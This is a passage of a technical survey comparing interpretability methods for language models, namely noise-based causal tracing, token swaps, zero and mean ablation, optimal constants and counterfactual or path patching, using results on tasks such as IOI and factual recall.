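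The result also depends on how finely one divides the model. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Yuetian Lu and colleagues tested whether a successful restoration of an MLP block could be traced to a single expert. Each block in their models combines the outputs of the few experts that a router has chosen for the token. In Qwen3-30B, restoring the whole block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average over 128 held-out facts. One expert accounted for about half of that (0.46), far more than the other active experts in the layer did on average. The effect vanished (−0.03) when they inserted the same expert's contribution from a different fact, so the restoration depended on the particular fact. In Mixtral, restoring the block in layer 19 also helped, but the expert they had singled out did worse than the other active one. The pair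 of experts that the router had chosen did better than other pairs.

### Why one prompt is attractive

Like IBCircuit's search, causal tracing works without hand-made corrupted prompts. A program can trace thousands of facts given only the position of each subject and the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The main alternative is to swap the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Both subjects must have the same number of tokens so that each activation has a matching position in the other prompt.

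Some tasks have no alternative prompt that lines up with the original token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", where the extra word shifts every later token by one place. Swapping two sentences in a set of directions also misaligns the tokens, and misspelling a word can too, by splitting it into more tokens. Noise leaves every token in its place, so a researcher could corrupt only the word "not".

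A logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the right one. A noised prompt has no right answer of its own that could serve as the wrong one, so the researcher has to take it from somewhere else. Lu and colleagues used the false answers in their dataset of facts.

### Noise compared with a swapped token

Zhang and Nanda tested whether corrupting a prompt's subject with noise leads to the same conclusions as swapping in another subject. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They ran GPT-2 XL on these prompts, corrupted the subject by each method, and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five adjacent layers. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as Meng and colleagues had found,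 but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.

Part of the peak comes from restoring several layers together. When the corruption was noise and the score was probability, restoring a window of layers gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Restoring single layers gave no strong peak in the middle of the network with either kind of corruption. The layers may work together, or restoring a window may block more of the corrupted signal. Either way, the result applies to a range of layers rather than to any one of them.

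Their second comparison used 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary". The change to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The labels below give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

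| Corruption | Score | Restoring it helps | Restoring it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
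| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With swaps, restoring the same five heads helped on all three scores. With noise, the list of heads changed with the score, and on two of the three scores it omitted 9.9, the only one of the three Name Mover Heads that either method detected. Swaps missed head 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but noise detected it. When the score is logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend, head 3.0 is the only difference between the two methods' lists.

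The clearest error involves head 0.10, a Duplicate Token Head. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps the model, but under noise it appears to hurt. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise, probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly. No experiment with swaps gave the head the wrong sign.

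Zhang and Nanda also measured where the Name Mover Heads attend. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention of 0.58. A swap preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, while noise splits the attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). They interpret the split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. But if noise only removed the information about which name is repeated, nothing would favor either of the first two names, so one would still expect a roughly even split.

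The next experiment is more convincing. Since the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers' attention, restoring them should repair the Name Movers' behaviour. After a swap it did, and the logit difference returned to 1.04 on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. After noise it reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise had evidently damaged something else that the Name Movers depend on. A researcher who relied on the noised run would conclude that the S-Inhibition Heads account for about half of the logit difference, when the swaps suggest that restoring these heads alone is enough to recover all of it.

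### Where noise does as well or better

Zhang and Nanda say that noise could conceivably produce illusory or inflated results, since the model wasn't trained on it, but they don't claim that it does. They recommend swapping in similar tokens whenever possible, and would use noise where tokens don't line up or no similar token exists.

Noise also does not always exaggerate peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers for different ones gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise to them. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same peaks.

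The choice of tokens to corrupt can matter more than the method of corrupting them. In another set of IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the second "John". Noise then found all three Name Mover Heads on every score. Swaps found all three on logit difference and KL divergence, but only one on probability. By logit difference, the two methods found the same heads.

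Noise can have an advantage when probability is the score. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves the original answer with a probability of about 0.03, so restoring a head can lower it by at most 0.03, which makes harmful heads hard to detect. Noise leaves the probability at about 0.13, so it has more room to fall. This explains why head 11.10 is missing from one of the swap rows in the table. However, the limited room to fall is better seen as a reason to avoid probability as a score, which is how Zhang and Nanda treat it.

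Noise did worse than swaps on other tasks. On Greater-Than, where the model has to continue a date with a later year, swaps identified heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 on all three scores, in line with earlier studies. Noise never detected 8.11, and under noise head 6.1 appeared harmful on logit difference but helpful on the other two scores. When the model had to complete a Python function's documentation, noise again gave a longer and less consistent list of heads, though both methods always included the two with the largest effects. So noise seems fairly reliable for heads with the largest effects but much less so for those near the threshold.

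### How much noise to add

The noise has to be strong enough to damage the model's answer. Meng and colleagues found that with noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the clean and corrupted runs differed so little that they could hardly measure the effect of restoring components. Heimersheim and Nanda say the method is highly sensitive to the noise level and that with slightly less noise the model can still find the right answer. They cite Zhang and Nanda for this, but the published experiments in that paper all use three standard deviations, so there is less direct evidence for a sharp threshold than the warning suggests.

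Weak noise also makes recovery scores unstable. Many studies report the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers. If noise lowers the probability from 27% to 8.5%, a random fluctuation of half a point counts as a recovery of about 3%. If it lowers the probability only to 26%, the same fluctuation counts as 50%. To limit this instability, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, averages over ten draws of noise and caps the most extreme recovery scores. Lu and colleagues instead kept only the facts where the noise did enough damage and the competing answers were single tokens. They had to test 390 facts for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to get 256 usable ones. This filtering makes the scores more stable but limits the results to facts that are easy to disrupt.

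The model may also repair some of the damage itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models often still answered correctly. Garg and Beck then restored clean activations one position at a time. In the first layers, restoring the corrupted positions had the largest effect. Deeper in the network, the effect shifted to positions they had left intact. Garg and Beck did not use Gaussian noise, but if models respond to it in a similar way, a causal trace would partly show where the network repairs its input as well as where it recalls the fact.

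The shape of the noise seems to matter less than its strength. Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Both damaged the answer less than the standard noise did, but enough for tracing. The Gaussian result is a little surprising, since noise that matches real embeddings should have roughly the same spread as the one-standard-deviation noise that was too weak. Perhaps noise does more damage in the directions along which real embeddings differ. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the peak stayed at the subject's last token, so it doesn't simply fall on the last corrupted token.

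The amount of noise used in a study can be hard to tell from the paper. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng and colleagues, gives a noise setting of 0.025 for GPT-J. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give 0.094 for the same model and say that they follow Meng and colleagues. If both numbers are standard deviations, the second is nearly four times the first.

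### Replacing the noise with a trained constant

Li and Janson keep the three runs but replace the subject's embeddings with a constant vector instead of adding noise to them. The vector is trained to do as little damage as possible beyond removing the subject. It is the same for every subject, so this is a total ablation, whereas adding noise is a partial one. They trained the vector on 60% of a set of factual prompts and compared the two methods on the rest, using GPT-2 XL. The last two rows of the table give the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

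| | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer after corruption (30.6% before) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Share recovered, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Share recovered, average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Nearly every layer seems to help a little with noise, whereas a few layers help a lot with the constant and most do almost nothing. The best window with the constant covered layers 30 to 34, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone. This removes much of the need for windows, and so much of the doubt about whether they exaggerate the effect of their layers.

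The higher peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the gap that remains after restoration. The score measures the same gap, so the training itself should raise the score. It should do so for every layer, however, so the drop from 7.0% to 1.7% in the middle layers is better evidence than the rise at the peak. Nobody knows the true importance of these layers, so a sharper picture could still be wrong. The method also loses part of the original appeal, because it needs a set of similar prompts to train on, whereas noise needs only one.

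### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusions by editing the model. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block so that the model outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. They chose a layer in the range that tracing had highlighted, and the edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked whether edits work better where tracing finds the fact. They traced each of 652 facts in GPT-J and edited it at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts seemed to lie well outside the layers that people usually edit, but editing the usual layers worked anyway. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the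 tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Much of that 94.7% probably reflects the last layer, since ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at all the others, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they edited the model to give the right answer on a noised prompt, the task most like tracing. The main result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so the problem isn't specific to noise.

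*Does Localization Inform Editing?* does not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute, and many layers could store a fact that only some of them actually store. Tracing shows where the information passes on a normal run, which may not be where an edit can change it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the trace found the right place, so ROME's success no longer counts for much in favour of causal tracing.

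Intervening on the model in a second way is a better check. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how irrelevant text changes Llama-3's answers. After a sentence about the Honda Civic, for instance, the model gave the original language of the film *A Secret* as Japanese instead of French. They added noise of three standard deviations to either the irrelevant sentence or the question, restored states one at a time, and found that information from the irrelevant sentence reached the last token between layers 17 and 24. When they blocked attention to that sentence in only layers 17 and 24, the probability of the answer it had suggested fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for two randomly chosen layers, and 465 of 1,000 answers switched to one based on the question.

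In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently, but some still do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it, again at three standard deviations, to models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. It adds noise only to the subject and leaves the masked positions unchanged.

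## The case for replacing a component with a constant

Noise leaves some of the original signal in place, and its effect changes with every draw. A constant avoids both problems. If a component gives the same output on every prompt, that output carries no information about the current prompt, and repeating the experiment gives the same result. Researchers also don't need a second prompt matched to the first. They do have to choose the constant, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use.

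### Zero and the mean

Setting an activation to zero requires no data, and in a transformer it is the same as deleting the component, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this to make models smaller. If the model can still perform a task after they zero-ablate a head, they can delete the head's weights, and the smaller model computes the same thing as the ablated one.

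Replacing a component's output with zero may not measure the component's importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. One way to make zero neutral is to train the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, so that later components learn to treat zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson object that retraining produces a different model from the one under study, and that dropout encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

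A head's activation on input x is A(x) = μ + v(x), where μ is its average over a reference set and v(x) is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, so it tests whether the model needs the head at all. Mean ablation removes only v(x), so it tests whether the model depends on the head to tell prompts apart. It therefore misses a head that gives the same output on every prompt, however much the model depends on that output, as does the noise in IBCircuit.

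The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. Every IOI prompt mentions two people and stops just before a name, so an average over IOI prompts preserves whatever the component usually contributes to predicting a name. An average over web text preserves much less of that. Ablating with IOI averages therefore tests whether a circuit accounts for the model's choice between "Mary" and "John", while ablating with web-text averages also tests whether it accounts for the model predicting a name at all. Two studies that both report "mean ablation" may therefore have tested different things.

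Averages can also leak information about individual prompts. Li and Janson average activations across 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position. IOI prompts vary in length, so only the longest ones contribute to the averages at the last positions. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its final position is its own activation. To avoid this, they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

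### Why zero can do less damage than the mean, or more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two constants in convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ablated more and more feature maps (the grids of values that the filters produce). Accuracy fell significantly less when they set the maps to zero than when they set each map to its mean over the training set. They used zero in all their other ablation experiments.

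In language models, zero ablation usually does more damage than mean ablation. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small and removed each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold. One task was to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters, excluding embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33%, leaving two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and the model still got every validation prompt right. The model kept 96.5% accuracy on IOI after they removed 72% of the parameters, and 99.8% on Greater-Than after they removed 83%.

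Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that zeros did more damage than means when they tested their copying circuits at the level of edges. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was at most 0.5% when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, while with means it ranged from 14% to 68% across the models they tested. But mean ablation can also be destructive. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits found with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, though one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

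The difference between images and text may come from the architectures. Morcos and colleagues' networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, so a unit outputs exactly zero when its feature is absent. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on the one image in ten that contains its feature and 0 on the others. Setting it to zero gives the correct value on nine images out of ten, whereas setting it to its mean, 0.5, gives the wrong value on all ten. The mean still has the lower average squared error (2.25 against 2.5), but accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, and zero leaves most images undisturbed. When an experimenter ablates many feature maps together, using the mean makes many absent features look faintly present at once.

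A transformer's attention head has no resting state in which it outputs zero. Its attention weights add up to 1, so it always passes on a mixture of vectors from the tokens it attends to. Li and Janson note that heads may attend to the start-of-text token when nothing else gives a strong signal. A head in this state adds a roughly constant vector to the residual stream, and the later layers have learned to work with it. Mean ablation keeps most of this vector, while zero ablation removes it and disturbs every later component that reads the stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues similarly explain that, in the acronym task, heads outside the main circuit supply it with information about token positions, and deleting those heads destroys this information.

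This explanation is plausible but untested, and one detail counts against it. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, which in its usual form subtracts a fixed average from each unit's input at test time. Mean ablation keeps that average correct, whereas zero ablation shifts the true average away from it, so mean ablation should have had an advantage. The reference sets also differed, since Morcos and colleagues averaged over photographs of ten kinds of object, and García-Carrasco and colleagues over prompts from a single template. The average activation over nearly identical prompts is close to the activation on any one of them, so mean ablation's advantage in language models may come partly from the narrow tasks.

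### The mean against patching between prompt pairs

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, froze nodes at their average over the whole training distribution. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one non-zero weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15 when all the others were frozen. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit that decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

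They chose the mean over zero, although they had picked the models' normalisation so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream. Their main argument compares using the mean with patching between prompt pairs. In one task, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in the definition, so patching in activations from the partner prompt leaves the correct name in place everywhere. A circuit can then omit the nodes that copy the name to the end of the prompt and still score well, because the patched activations supply it. Averages over the training data contain no particular name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

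In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to reach but gave less satisfying circuits. A harder test isn't necessarily better, but they identify a specific step that patching misses. Patching would detect this step if the variable names differed between the two prompts in each pair. It misses whatever the prompts share, so the weakness lies in the choice of pairs as much as in the method.

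They also answer three objections to mean ablation from Chan and colleagues, who developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing:

- The mean can push a model into abnormal states. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that abnormal values should hurt performance much more often than they help.
- The effect on measured performance is unpredictable. They accept that this adds variance, but expect it to make circuits look larger than they are rather than smaller.
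- The mean removes variation that the model may need. They therefore run the reverse experiment, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, and performance collapses.

The replies to the first two objections are weaker because the errors are not random. Gao and colleagues search for the smallest working circuit with an optimiser, which will use any average that happens to help. After pruning, they also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, and say it is unclear whether this is principled. The reverse experiment shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that the model does not use the variation outside it.

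They concede that mean ablation falls short of causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on the training data without harming performance. This requirement was much harder for their circuits to meet, and they think some version of it is necessary for full confidence in a circuit. They call mean ablation a strictly weaker test, which is true of their results but not in general. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 equally often and the next component squares it. Swapping one value for the other leaves the output at 1, but substituting the mean, 0, changes the output to 0. The node would therefore pass causal scrubbing's test but fail mean ablation.

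### Deletion and spoofing

The squaring example also shows why the mean can be a poor constant. The later computation gives the same result for +1 and −1, so ablating the node should do no harm. Replacing the activation with a constant +1 does none, but the mean lies between the two values, so its square is less than 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the model's output is a linear function of the activation and one measures damage by squared error. Most components feed into highly nonlinear computations, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

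Li and Janson begin their case for a better constant by distinguishing deletion (lost information) from spoofing (misleading information). A less extreme version of their example shows how much this distinction can matter. Suppose there are only two inputs, x and x′, which are equally common, and the model relies on a single component to tell them apart. It gives one label a probability of 0.99 on x and the other label a probability of 0.99 on x′.

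If the component's information disappeared, the best prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output would be 0.64 nats. If the experimenter instead runs the model on x with the component's activation from x′, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, and the divergence is 4.50 nats. Resample ablation draws the right activation half the time and the wrong one half the time, so the average divergence is 2.25 nats. Losing the information accounts for 0.64 nats of that average, and spoofing accounts for the other 1.61.

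The model does produce the misleading activation in this example, so a normal replacement can still mislead. An abnormal replacement is also harmless if later components respond to it as they did to the original. Li and Janson therefore consider spoofing a more precise concern than whether an activation is off-distribution.

### The constant that does least damage

Optimal ablation looks for the constant that misleads the model least. Write M(x) for the model's normal output and M(x; a) for its output when the component's activation is fixed at a. The average damage from the constant a is

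g(a) = E[L(M(X; a), M(X))],

where X is a random prompt from the task and L is the loss, here the KL divergence. The optimal constant a\* is the value of a that makes g(a) as small as possible. Li and Janson define the component's importance as g(a\*), which is the damage that remains when the model does as well as it can without the component's information about the prompt.

They prove that no total ablation does less damage than replacing the component with the best constant. Let B be the replacement another total ablation uses. B can be fixed, such as zero or the mean, or random, such as the component's activation on another prompt.

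1. By the definition of total ablation, B is independent of the prompt X. Knowing that B takes a particular value b therefore says nothing about X, and the average damage in that case is g(b).
2. The overall damage is the average of g(b) over the values that B can take, or E[g(B)].
3. Since a\* minimises g, g(b) is at least g(a\*) for every b. An average of such values cannot be below g(a\*) either.

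The first step of the argument fails for counterfactual patching, because the replacement depends on the prompt. The replacement may carry useful information, so in principle it can do less damage than any constant.

There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They tested every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, ablating one at a time. For the median component, the last column gives the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each alternative.

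| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal constant's damage as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

By the paper's argument, any damage that other total ablations do beyond that of the optimal constant is entirely spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than they do. For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation would then not come from lost information. Counterfactual patching does about as much damage as the optimal constant for the median component but more than eight times as much on average, so most of the difference in the averages must come from the half of the components where patching does relatively more damage.

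Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, every possible value may point to some particular input, leaving no neutral value to use. The measured damage then overestimates the effect of deleting the component.

Li and Janson also suggest testing what kind of information a component carries by training k constants and using whichever does the least damage on each prompt. If the damage is close to zero, the component could be only sorting prompts into k types. The method is no longer total ablation, because the choice of constant can convey up to log₂ k bits about the prompt.

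### Circuits under each replacement

For whole circuits, the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. A method such as ACDC, which tests edges one after another, would have to retrain the constants at every step. Li and Janson therefore developed uniform gradient sampling, a search that learns a probability of keeping each edge and can train the constants at the same time. The search accounts for a large part of their results, whichever replacement they use. With counterfactual patching on IOI, for example, it found a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220 and 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC.

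They then ran the same search with four replacements and compared the losses of the best circuits. At 1,000 edges on IOI, about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, the loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The differences were larger for smaller circuits, and optimal constants also gave the lowest loss on Greater-Than.

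The proof does not guarantee this result. In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson trained only one constant per component and used it at every token position after the first, whereas their means varied by position. A constant restricted in this way could have done worse than the means, but it did better. Because it doesn't depend on position, researchers can also use it on ordinary text, where token positions don't correspond from one prompt to the next.

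Li and Janson also evaluated the circuits earlier researchers had found by hand for the two tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found one on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other three replacements, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had 84% to 85% less loss on IOI and 70% to 84% less on Greater-Than.

They take this as evidence for their method. The hand-found circuits are based on a detailed understanding of what each part does, so they probably contain the important components and should score well on a good measure. The circuits score poorly with the other replacements because the ablated components keep sending misleading signals into the circuit.

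Another explanation is that trained constants can improve any circuit, good or bad. If they repair some of the damage from leaving out important components, they will also narrow the gap between a mediocre circuit and the best one. Comparing the hand-found circuits with randomly chosen circuits of the same size would help to separate the two explanations, since constants that improve every circuit would improve the random ones too.

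### What a fitted constant can carry

An optimal constant can hold a great deal of information about the task, even though it holds none about the current prompt. In GPT-2 small, a separate constant for each head and MLP block gives more than 18,000 trainable numbers. Optimisation can encode in them whatever the prompts have in common, such as the kind of word that usually comes next.

On the Greater-Than task, a model that always answers "99" gets every prompt right, so constants alone could produce perfect accuracy. When García-Carrasco and colleagues used zero ablation to remove about half of GPT-2 small, accuracy on this task unexpectedly jumped to 100%, and they suspect that the ablated model was doing something similar. KL divergence would be high for such a model, because the full model spreads its probability over many years. But constants could also be trained to match the full model's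 average distribution over years, which would lower the divergence without comparing any dates.

Some studies partly correct for this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside the circuit with means. It also scores a model in which every node is set to its mean, and measures the circuit's performance relative to that baseline, so the circuit gets no credit for what the constants achieve by themselves. This correction can't remove what the constants achieve in combination with the circuit, and optimal ablation trains them for that combined performance.

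The procedure also resembles a way of compressing networks. Li and Janson point out that some pruning methods replace a removed block with a bias trained to minimise the smaller network's loss. Engineers only need the smaller network to perform well, but someone using it to explain the original model also needs it to work in the same way as the original, which minimising the loss doesn't ensure.

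Li and Janson accept part of this objection, conceding that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. That is hard to reconcile with their own test case, IOI, where the Backup Name Mover Heads take over when an experimenter knocks out the Name Mover Heads. A constant that encouraged this takeover would lower the loss and make the Name Mover Heads look less important than they are in a normal run.

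Li and Janson also replaced the output of all the later attention layers at the last token with trained constants, then disturbed the remaining signal and compared the outputs of the altered and full models. The two responded more similarly than when the experiment used the tuned lens, a trained linear map that predicts the final state from an earlier one. The constants therefore seem to leave more of the model's own processing intact than the tuned lens does. However, the tuned lens is a different kind of tool, and this comparison doesn't test whether a circuit contains the right components.

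The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the one Li and Janson draw. It shows that when zero, mean or resample ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage cannot come from losing more information about the prompt. This does not establish that the smallest possible damage is the right measure of importance, because the constant that minimizes damage may also compensate for the loss. High damage under optimal ablation is therefore fairly good evidence that the model needs the component's response to individual prompts, but low damage is weaker evidence that the component does nothing.

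Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits give the same answers as the full model, counting the prompts the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. An accurate explanation of the model should reproduce its mistakes too. The table gives the rate of agreement for hand-found circuits on IOI and on a task where a small transformer completes the documentation of a Python function.

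| Task | Replacement | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | Counterfactual patching | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI | Optimal constant | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | Mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Documentation | Counterfactual patching | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Documentation | Optimal constant | 81.6% | 42.5% |

On IOI, where the model chooses between two names, the circuit with optimal constants picks the right name in 90% of the cases where GPT-2 small picks the wrong one. The circuit therefore solves the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. This is probably because GPT-2 small's errors are so rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) that fitting constants to the average loss does little to preserve them. Counterfactual patching reproduces more of the errors, but it also turns more of the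 correct answers into wrong ones, so it may match some of the errors only because it makes more mistakes overall. On the documentation task, optimal constants did best at reproducing both the model's errors and its correct answers.

The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce depend on components that had been replaced with constants. Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the IOI circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had matched nearly all of the model's correct answers without these heads, even though their response to individual prompts helps determine when the model fails.

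Constants have also had a mixed record as a way of finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested edge attribution patching in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, with three kinds of replacement activation: counterfactual, mean and optimal constant. They scored the circuits by how far their performance was from the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, counterfactual patching scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual patching to do best, because they also used it to evaluate the circuits.

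Mueller and colleagues ran one test that avoids this advantage, using a model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. They measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual patching 0.73. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that constants do at least about as well as counterfactual patching when the correct circuit is known. None of these results is a full test of Li and Janson's method, because Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants in advance instead of training them together with the circuit. They did this to save computing time, and report that optimal ablation becomes impractically slow as models grow.

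## The case for replacing a component with its value on another input

An average or a trained constant may be a value that the component never produces on any prompt. To use a value that it does produce, the researcher runs the model on a second input, saves the component's activation, and inserts it into the run under study. Later components then receive the kind of value they received in training, though perhaps not in combination with the run's other activations. The researcher no longer has to choose a constant but does have to choose the second input, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

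### One prompt, three replacements

Suppose the component under test is head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover Head. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends to "Mary" and raises the logit for "Mary".

Resample ablation picks the second prompt at random from the task, and the researcher averages the results over many such prompts. If the second prompt is "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", head 9.9 now promotes "Alice". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls because the head promotes "Mary" less, but the boost to "Alice" hardly affects it. The KL divergence is sensitive to both changes, so wrongly promoting "Alice" also increases it.

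Counterfactual patching uses a deliberately chosen partner prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The two prompts have the same length, grammar, place and object, so any change in the output must come from the change in the repeated name. Head 9.9 now promotes "John" instead of "Mary", and both the lost support for "Mary" and the added support for "John" lower the logit difference. If the researcher replaced every activation this way, the model would behave exactly as it does on the partner prompt, and the average logit difference would go from 3.56 to roughly −3.56. Removing only the information about which name is repeated should bring it to about zero. By this measure, a counterfactual patch can therefore look about twice as damaging as the loss of information alone.

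Both methods change the component's output for everything that reads it. Path patching changes it for one reader only. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, affects the answer by steering head 9.9:

1. Run the model on the partner prompt and save the output of head 8.6.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Recompute head 9.9 on the original prompt, with the contribution from head 8.6 swapped for the saved one and every other contribution unchanged.
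4. Insert the new output of head 9.9 into the original run, let the later layers respond, and measure the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish two cases that look the same when whole components are patched. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens its signal. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second case. They suggest starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and turning to paths once a few components stand out.

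### Two directions, two conclusions

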